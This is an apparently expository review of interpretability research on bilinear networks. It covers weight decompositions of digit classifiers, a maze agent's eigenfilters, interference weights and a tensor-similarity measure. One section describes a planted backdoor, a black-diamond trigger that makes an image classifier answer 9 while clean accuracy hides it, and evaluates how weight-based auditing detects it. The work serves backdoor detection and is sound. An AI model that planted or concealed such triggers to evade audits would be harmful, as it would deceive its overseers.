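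The network classifies about 85% of test images correctly. Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. They prove a bound on how far truncation can move the network's weights but have none for the prediction error, so they measured these figures on test images. The error dipped, rather than rising smoothly, after they had removed about 90% of the dimensions. This may be because the last of a long tail of accidental correlations had gone, though they say they are uncertain about the cause.

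### What a layer-by-layer decomposition misses

For comparison, Dooms and colleagues applied an ordinary singular value decomposition to each layer separately and calculated an effective number of dimensions at each bond.

| Method | Bond 0 | Bond 1 | Bond 2 | Bond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of separate layers | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Decomposition of the whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

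A layer can write strongly in directions that later layers ignore. Suppose it writes 10 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and the next layer multiplies A by 0.01 and B by 1. The first layer examined alone seems to be mostly about A, but after the next layer A contributes 0.1 and B contributes 1. Any method that ranks a middle layer's interactions by their size in that layer has this problem, including the ranking of the negation circuit's interactions.

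The value of 2.1 exaggerates the contrast because it comes mostly from the constant input. When Dooms and colleagues left the constant out, the effective number was about 14 at every bond, still much smaller than 83.4. They think the value of 14 may reflect how many dimensions the images themselves have.

### A deep network that is nearly shallow

The constant also explains why the network is easy to read. An interaction between a feature and the constant 1 is the feature times a weight, so it is linear. In the first two layers, such interactions make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices. These layers mostly add up patterns from the image, and the third layer does most of the multiplying of features with each other.

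Dooms and colleagues took the leading eigenvector for each digit in the last layer and traced it back to pixels through the linear part of the earlier layers. The resulting pictures look like prototypes of the ten digits. The second positive eigenvector often shows a digit's most prominent stroke, and negative ones tend to show a stroke that would turn the digit into another, such as one that closes the top of a 5 to make a 9. The pictures come from the weights alone, as their online tutorial, CompInterp, says. But unlike the pictures from a one-layer MNIST classifier, they are approximate, because the tracing leaves out the quadratic part of two layers.

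A small quadratic weight can still matter on some inputs. If a layer computes 3z + z², the linear term is six times the quadratic term at z = 0.5, but the quadratic term is larger when z is above 3. The 90% figure describes the weights, and Dooms and colleagues don't report what share of the output on real images is linear.

They also explain one prediction, for a 3 that looks like a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect is one for 9, and the network answers 3 only because many weak negative features lower the score for 9. Someone who looked only at the leading features would wrongly predict 9.

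This may not be much evidence about depth, because extra layers add little in this network. Dooms and colleagues trained versions with one to four layers, and the one-layer version reached 83.8% accuracy, 1.6 points below the three-layer one. A purely linear model reached 23%, so one round of multiplication is essential and the rest add a little. The result shows that a whole-network decomposition can reveal that a three-layer network is close to a one-layer network, but not what the decomposition would look like in a network that needs all its layers. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions across layers to be harder to interpret.

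Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) later argued more generally, in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, that layer boundaries need not match meaningful units of computation, since a calculation spread over several layers can often be flattened into fewer. The SVHN classifier is a good example because its three layers mostly don't have separate mechanisms.

Extending the approach to larger architectures has been slow. The group's project page, CompInterp (2025), described work on convolutional networks and transformers as under way. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have since reused the backward calculation on their two-layer attention transformer, but to compare versions of the network, not to break it into readable parts. They also tested a one-layer SVHN classifier for a hidden backdoor.

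### Filters in a maze-playing agent

The maze agent differs from the classifiers in both its task and its layers. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it earns. The agents play ProcGen, a set of simple games with automatically generated levels. In the maze game, a mouse must find a piece of cheese.

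The network is a simplified version of IMPALA, a convolutional design for game-playing agents. A convolution slides a small filter over an image, so its output at each position depends only on the patch around it. Oozeer and colleagues replaced each ReLU convolution with a bilinear one, which multiplies the responses of two filters. A patch K pixels wide and high with n channels (numbers per pixel) can be written as a list of nK² numbers, and the product of the two responses is a quadratic form in that list. For a 3 by 3 filter with 32 channels, the interaction matrix would be 288 by 288. Its eigenvectors have the shape of filters, so the researchers call them eigenfilters, and the network applies the same ones at every position.

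The output direction here is a weighting of the layer's output channels. To find one for cheese, the researchers trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations, on 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8, 14) and 2,000 without cheese there. A probe has a weight for every position and channel, so they used a singular value decomposition to separate position from channel and took the leading channel pattern as the output direction. This pattern explained 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and 16 patterns were needed to explain 90%.

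The top positive eigenfilter for this direction responds to many parts of the maze but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative one lowers the response elsewhere without erasing it at the cheese, so together they detect cheese. Similarly, a negative eigenvector for the digit 1 probably corrects a positive one that responds to 4s. The researchers found this by comparing the filters' activations on pairs of mazes with and without cheese.

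Probes for cheese on the outputs of the network's residual blocks had F1 scores of about 99% or higher. A residual block adds the result of its convolution to its input, so it can pass information along unchanged. Probes on the bilinear convolutions' results before that addition scored between 0% and 69%, and always answering "yes" would score 67% on a balanced set. The information about cheese therefore seems to travel mostly around the bilinear convolutions, and even a perfect probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe detects.

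### What the maze ablations removed

To test whether the eigenfilters cause the agent's behavior, Oozeer and colleagues deleted some of them and had the agent play 20 fixed mazes with a limit of 200 steps. The agent still solved the mazes without the last convolutional layer, but needed more steps. Keeping two eigenfilters per output channel in that layer fully restored its performance. Two per channel were also enough when they truncated every convolutional layer at once. With one per channel in every layer, the agent made some wrong moves before solving the maze, and with none it failed.

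The recovery with two eigenvalues can't show that the agent's computation is low-rank. Each output channel is the product of two filters, and the matrix of such a product has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping both leaves the layer unchanged. Oozeer and colleagues note that the spectrum for a single channel has just two eigenvalues and that the two filters have to work together.

A test on the last hidden layer is more informative because each action's score combines many neurons there. Each action's matrix therefore has many sizeable eigenvalues, one of them much larger than the others. Using only the top eigenvector for each action kept the success rate near 100%. However, this rate only measures whether the agent succeeds within 200 steps, so it could have stayed near 100% even if the agent took longer routes.

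None of these deletions targeted the cheese detector specifically. Deleting every eigenfilter in every convolutional layer removed the detector along with everything else the convolutions compute, so the agent's failure doesn't show that it needed the detector. The other tests truncated individual channels and actions, while the cheese direction is a mixture of channels. The paper's claim to have shown that the probes matter causally therefore goes beyond what the experiment showed. A direct test would be to delete the two cheese eigenfilters and see whether the agent still heads for (8, 14), then delete eigenfilters from a random mixture of channels as a control.

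### Weights, data and the price in accuracy

| Network | Read from the weights alone | Needed data | Compared with an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MNIST (Pearce and colleagues) | Eigenvectors of both layers and their pictures | A test of the explanation, which nobody has reported | No comparison reported |
| Three-layer SVHN (Dooms and colleagues) | Ranking of directions and digit pictures | Accuracy after truncation | 85.4% against 87.3% for ReLU |
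| Maze agent (Oozeer and colleagues) | Eigenfilters for a given channel or action | Cheese probe, description of the eigenfilters, deletions | Similar or better returns in four games |

Interpreting the maze agent relied most on data. Oozeer and colleagues found its parts hard to interpret from the weights alone, and even the inputs that activated an eigenvector most were often uninformative. Their network also uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Max-pooling isn't polynomial, so neither the tree nor the whole-network ranking could be applied directly across it.

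Dooms and colleagues' bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones at every depth, although they describe the accuracy as matching. With three layers, the bilinear network makes about 15% more errors than the ReLU network. They add that longer training helps ReLU networks but sometimes doesn't help bilinear ones, so the gap may not close where data is scarce. In the games, the bilinear agent generally learned faster and earned more reward than a ReLU version of the same simplified network. However, Oozeer and colleagues tested only the easy setting, and the bilinear agent's estimates of future reward were less accurate.

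Pearce and colleagues tried to obtain a deep bilinear network with less compute by converting an existing model. They removed the nonlinear function from the gates of TinyLlama, a language model with 22 layers and 1.1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it. Removing the function at once or gradually led to the same loss. After 500 million tokens, the converted model had a validation loss of 2.354 and was still improving, compared with 2.294 for the ordinary model after 105 million tokens of the same text. They did not decompose the converted model, and they warn that conversion may change a model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways. The converted model's eigenvectors might therefore reveal little about the original.

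## What did reading the weights find that activation-based methods would have missed?

Bilinear networks tend to be slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, but their weights are easier to read. The loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if the weights reveal something that methods for ordinary networks would miss. Pearce and colleagues expect that they will, but they support their results with random baselines and don't run a competing method on the same question.

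### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare reading the weights with an activation-based method suited to the question, on the same trained network. One method would have to find something the other doesn't. Knowing the right answer in advance also helps, since the extra findings may be false.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of reading the weights with using SAEs, transcoders, probes or saliency maps on a bilinear network. Oozeer and colleagues combined the two approaches in the maze agent, using a probe to find the direction for cheese and the weights to decompose it, but they didn't compare them.

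*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an SAE and a transcoder on an MLP whose correct decomposition is known, because its output is a sum of a few fixed vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder's final reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the vectors it learned had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity with the true ones. Both methods learn from activations, so this comparison doesn't involve reading weights. But a similar test could be run on the bilinear network that learned Casper's labelling rule, by training a transcoder on it and checking whether the transcoder recovers the template of the 1.

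### Four candidate findings

For a one-layer bilinear network, an activation-based method could in principle have made every finding, if the analyst can choose the inputs. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a score with respect to each pixel, which for a score pᵀMp is 2Mp. An image with only pixel i lit, at brightness 1, therefore gives twice the i-th column of M, and 784 such images, one for each pixel, give a digit's entire matrix without anyone reading the weights. The two approaches differ in practice because people normally run activation-based methods on real data.

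The border weights in the overfitted digit classifiers are the most promising candidate for something activation-based methods would have missed. An SAE or transcoder trained on digits would probably miss them, because border pixels almost never have ink. But an ordinary saliency map would show them. The gradient for an image p is 2 Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·p)vᵢ, where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors' pixel pictures, so if the image matches one of these pictures, the gradient shows the whole picture, including the parts where the image is blank. Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness would hide the border. Pearce and colleagues needed no images to draw the pictures, but they used a dataset to find the rarely used pixels for their border mask.

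Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had already found the labelling rule in Casper's original network, using activation-based methods and a hint. In the bilinear network, a saliency map would have been enough. One large eigenvalue dominates, so the gradient is approximately 2λ(v·p + β)v, where β is a shift from the biases, and almost any image gives the same picture of the 1 with a different strength and sign. A probe would have been less useful, because training one requires guessing the rule first. Pearce and colleagues extracted the template without data.

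An SAE alone would have found features for gloom and negation, but it would not have shown that the layer multiplies them to compute the AND in the negation circuit. Gradients could have shown this, but only with more than one test input. A transcoder would probably have learned something close to the AND. If s is the amount of gloom and n the amount of negation, a transcoder feature that computes ReLU(s + n − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0, as the product sn does. On very gloomy text without a negation, such as s = 2 and n = 0, the feature outputs 1 but the product is 0. Reading the weights of the negation circuit also depended heavily on text.

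The low-rank structure is the only candidate that is strictly a property of the weights, but the evidence for it in language models comes from text. Gradients can give similar evidence, because if only a few eigenvectors of Q matter, the gradients 2Qx collected over many tokens will lie close to a few directions.

It isn't clear that activation-based methods would have missed any of the four findings. Reading the weights made some of them quicker to find and, in the image networks, removed the need to guess which inputs to try.

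### Measuring whether two networks compute the same function

The most direct comparison is in the May 2026 study by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who wanted to measure how similar the functions of two networks are, for example two checkpoints (saved copies) from the same training run. The measure had to work without a dataset, be unaffected by weight changes that leave the function unchanged, and take little compute even for large networks.

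The simplest weight-based measure, matrix cosine, puts all of a network's weights in one long list and computes the cosine similarity between two networks' lists. It can give a low score to networks that compute the same function. For example, a bilinear neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and so does a neuron with w and v exchanged, but their lists, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0. Behavioural similarity, the usual activation-based measure, compares the two networks' outputs on a dataset. It doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged, but it can't detect a difference that appears only on inputs outside the dataset.

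The proposed measure, tensor similarity, is a cosine between functions. For two interaction matrices A and B, its inner product is tr(A) tr(B) + 2 tr(AB), the average product of the two functions' outputs on normally distributed inputs. The similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

Two networks can have a moderate similarity without sharing a mechanism. For example, the functions x₁² and x₂² share no weights, but their similarity is 1/3, because their inner product is 1 · 1 + 2 · 0 = 1 and each function's inner product with itself is 1 + 2 = 3. They are similar because both are large whenever the whole input is large, and neither is ever negative.

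The measure can be applied to a single output, called a slice, such as the score for the digit 9. It can also compare a network with the difference between two others. For deeper networks, it is calculated layer by layer, averaging over the order of the inputs only within each layer, because averaging over the whole network at once would take too much computation.

### A black diamond that means 9

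A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted one in a classifier for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. The classifier has one bilinear layer with 256 neurons and no biases. In the attack phase, 10% of the training images had a small black diamond in the upper-right corner and the label 9, whatever digit they showed.

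The attack worked on 96% of images with the diamond. On clean images, accuracy remained at 85% for training data and 81% for test data, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

To compare the measures, the researchers calculated Δ, the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. For example, averages of 0.90 and 0.66 give a Δ of 0.24. A higher Δ means that the measure separates the two groups of checkpoints more clearly.

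| Measure | Input data | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural similarity | Clean images | 0.09 |
| Matrix cosine | None | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | None | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | None | 0.43 |
| Behavioural similarity | Images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints better than the two other methods an auditor could use without knowing the trigger, and the slice for 9 located the change in the right output. This is the best evidence so far that weights can reveal something activations on ordinary data do not.

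However, the result for clean images was almost guaranteed, because the comparison included no images with the diamond and a successful backdoor barely changes behaviour on clean images. When the researchers included the diamond, behavioural similarity had the highest Δ of all. The experiment therefore mostly compares sets of inputs, and the measure covers more inputs than the clean dataset does.

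A stronger activation-based method would use random inputs. For a one-layer network, tensor similarity by definition compares outputs averaged over normally distributed inputs, so running both checkpoints on enough images of random noise would give almost the same number. The researchers object to sampling because halving the error takes four times as many samples. Their formula is exact and fast, which matters if the measure is used as a training objective, but it didn't detect anything that running the checkpoints on noise images would have missed.

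The reported values don't include a Δ for the same amount of further training without the diamond, so some of the 0.24 could come from ordinary drift between checkpoints. The same Δ can mean different things for different measures, because some vary more than others during normal training. The auditor also needs a checkpoint from before the attack, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have.

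Tensor similarity shows that the function changed and which output changed most, but not that a diamond is responsible. A harmless change to how the network recognises a 9 would also lower the similarity. The paper acknowledges that its experiments demonstrate detection better than attribution to specific parts of the network. For a one-layer network, a simple next step would be to subtract the old interaction matrix for 9 from the new one and draw the leading eigenvectors of the difference as pictures. If a diamond appeared in the upper-right corner, the weights would have revealed the trigger itself.

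### Forgetting, modular addition and language

The other three experiments follow changes during training. In the first, the researchers trained the SVHN classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time. After adding 9, they continued training on all ten digits as a control, then removed 9 from the data, and finally put it back. Each stage lasted 20 epochs and reached a validation accuracy of 83% to 85%.

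Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints trained with the digit 9 from those trained without it. Comparing the raw weights or the networks' outputs showed the same division much more faintly. In the slice for 9, checkpoints from before the network learned the digit resembled those from after it forgot the digit, and both groups were nearly orthogonal to the rest. Almost all of the drop in similarity when the researchers removed 9 from training was in this slice.

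They also trained a second network from a different random start and took the difference between its weights before and after it learned the digit 9. The first network's similarity to this difference rose and fell as it learned, forgot and relearned the digit. Matching a change across two separately trained networks is harder than comparing checkpoints from one run, and matrix cosine generally can't do it. But the experiment doesn't reveal anything that activations would miss, since showing the classifier some 9s and counting its mistakes would also reveal the forgetting.

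The second experiment trained a network with a single bilinear layer of 64 neurons on modular addition. Given two numbers a and b, the network had to output the remainder of a + b after division by 113. It trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 100,000 steps. Networks trained on this task often memorise their training pairs quickly and only much later begin to answer new pairs correctly, which is known as grokking.

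A table of similarities between all pairs of checkpoints showed three blocks, which correspond to the initial network, the memorising network and the final one. The network's function kept changing after accuracy on new inputs had become perfect. Networks solve this task by representing numbers as waves of certain frequencies, and the frequencies settled only near the end of training. The loss was still falling until then, so a loss curve would also show that something was changing, but it can't measure how much the function changed, as tensor similarity does.

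The third experiment compared the 101 checkpoints of the two-layer bilinear-attention transformer, which was trained on about 3.9 billion tokens of The Pile. The model has no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, fewer than 800,000 of them in the attention layers. The researchers compared the checkpoints using tensor similarity, matrix cosine, behavioural similarity on Pile text for both internal activations and outputs, and output similarity on random inputs. They report that the existing measures distinguish only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity shows several distinct phases with sharp transitions. They give no summary number like Δ for this experiment.

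The right answer is unknown here. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens kept changing for most of training, so it's plausible that the function it computes did too. But normally distributed inputs don't correspond to any real text, so some of the transitions could be changes that have no noticeable effect on the model's output.

In an appendix, the researchers tested how much the choice of random inputs matters. They trained small bilinear networks to pick the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions and five random starts for each. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with output similarity on the networks' own inputs. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so it was almost never the second-highest and the networks learned never to choose it. The correlation there fell to 0.61, which the researchers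 attribute to the many weights that no longer affected the answer.

### Weights that never matter

An analyst who reads the weights therefore risks the opposite mistake of finding interactions that never matter on real inputs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. Language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions overlap. When an analyst rewrites the weights as connections between features, the overlaps produce connections that training had no reason to create.

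The negation circuit's interaction table covers 2,048 input features in 512 dimensions, so it must contain some interference. If the not-good feature's matrix had only its two largest eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, two features pointing in random directions would still have an interaction of typical size √(0.62² + 0.66²)/512 ≈ 0.002. The measured standard deviation for ordinary pairs is 0.004, so interference from the circuit itself could account for a good part of that spread. The 15 interactions that Pearce and colleagues show are much larger, so they are less likely to be interference.

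However, size does not reliably separate intended connections from interference. Olah and colleagues' simplest toy model represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the intended connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so a cutoff could not separate them. They ask readers to treat the note as a colleague's preliminary findings and to have low confidence in its claims.

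Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Strange pairs in Pearce and colleagues' TinyStories results, such as "##ac" after "somet", may have the same cause. Turner and colleagues also found large weights that improve predictions. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters.

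One reply is that interference weights are real connections and affect the output when the right input comes along. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that they are one cause of adversarial examples, much like the border weights in the MNIST classifiers. Interference weights are a distraction for someone who wants to know how the network normally recognises a 3, but they matter to someone who wants to know how an attacker could fool it. Olah and colleagues suspect that they matter much less for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but aren't fully convinced. Planted backdoors are a reason to be cautious about ignoring these weights, because a backdoor also has little effect on ordinary inputs.

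Another reply is to filter the weights using data. Turner and colleagues scored each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions on real text. They used about 537 million tokens, more than five times as many as they had trained the model on. Deleting the 70% of weights with the lowest scores raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Ranking the weights by size instead worked much worse. "Utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective continuations of "IN".

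The description of the model is still long after filtering. Rewriting the model as connections between tokens, positions and features had expanded it to about 331 million weights, so the remaining 15% come to about 50 million. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% improved the model's predictions on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might have far fewer important connections in another basis.

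Eigenvectors are an alternative basis that is less affected by this problem because each one combines many overlapping connections. But ranking them by eigenvalue still ranks them by size, and nobody has tested that ranking by truncating a bilinear language model and measuring the loss.

### What ordinary language models still need data for

In 2026 researchers have also studied the parameters of ordinary transformers. No exact formula decomposes these parameters, so researchers need data even to find the units. Bushnaq and colleagues optimised their decomposition over text and split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which have a noticeable effect. They also trained a second network to estimate which pieces matter at each token, and on average 205 do.

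The researchers came close to a fair test by training transcoders on the same model. When they replaced all four MLPs with each method's reconstruction, the parameter pieces raised the prediction error less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. They concede that this comparison is arguably unfair, because the pieces were optimised to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders only had to reproduce each layer. When they trained both methods on the same objectives, the parameter method no longer had a clear advantage, although it still performed more consistently across objectives it hadn't been trained on. They also found pieces of attention that work across several heads, which activation-based methods have struggled to find. They used data to select and label those pieces as well.

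*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) takes its units from the weights and uses data only to determine which ones are active. It studies the gated MLPs in current language models, whose neurons are approximately bilinear when strongly active. Like the AND in the negation circuit, a bilinear neuron's output is a difference of two squares. For weight vectors w and v, the squares measure the input along w + v and w − v, so these are natural directions to read. If w and v have the same length, these are exactly the neuron's eigenvectors. Keeping only the roughly 50 most active neurons at each token preserved the model's predictions better than transcoder features did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The neurons matched or beat learned dictionaries in simple probing tests, but were worse at detecting fine-grained concepts such as particular word pairs. Individual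 neurons also responded to several unrelated things, except at their highest activations. So although the directions come from the weights, an analyst still needs text to find out which part of a neuron's activation range has a clear meaning.

Checking explanations also requires data. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program describing those places. A good description had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect while covering no more than half of all tokens. They then tested the program on text that hadn't been used to write it.

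They compared two models trained to have mostly zero weights with two ordinary, dense ones. The strictest test repeated the check on ten separate samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably.

| Model | Explained on the original text | Explained on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
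| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights, and "explained" means having a description of when a weight matters, not of what it computes. The model in the last row is the closest to those people use. About one in eight of its nonzero weights seemed to have a simple explanation, but almost none did when the researchers tested the explanations on more text.
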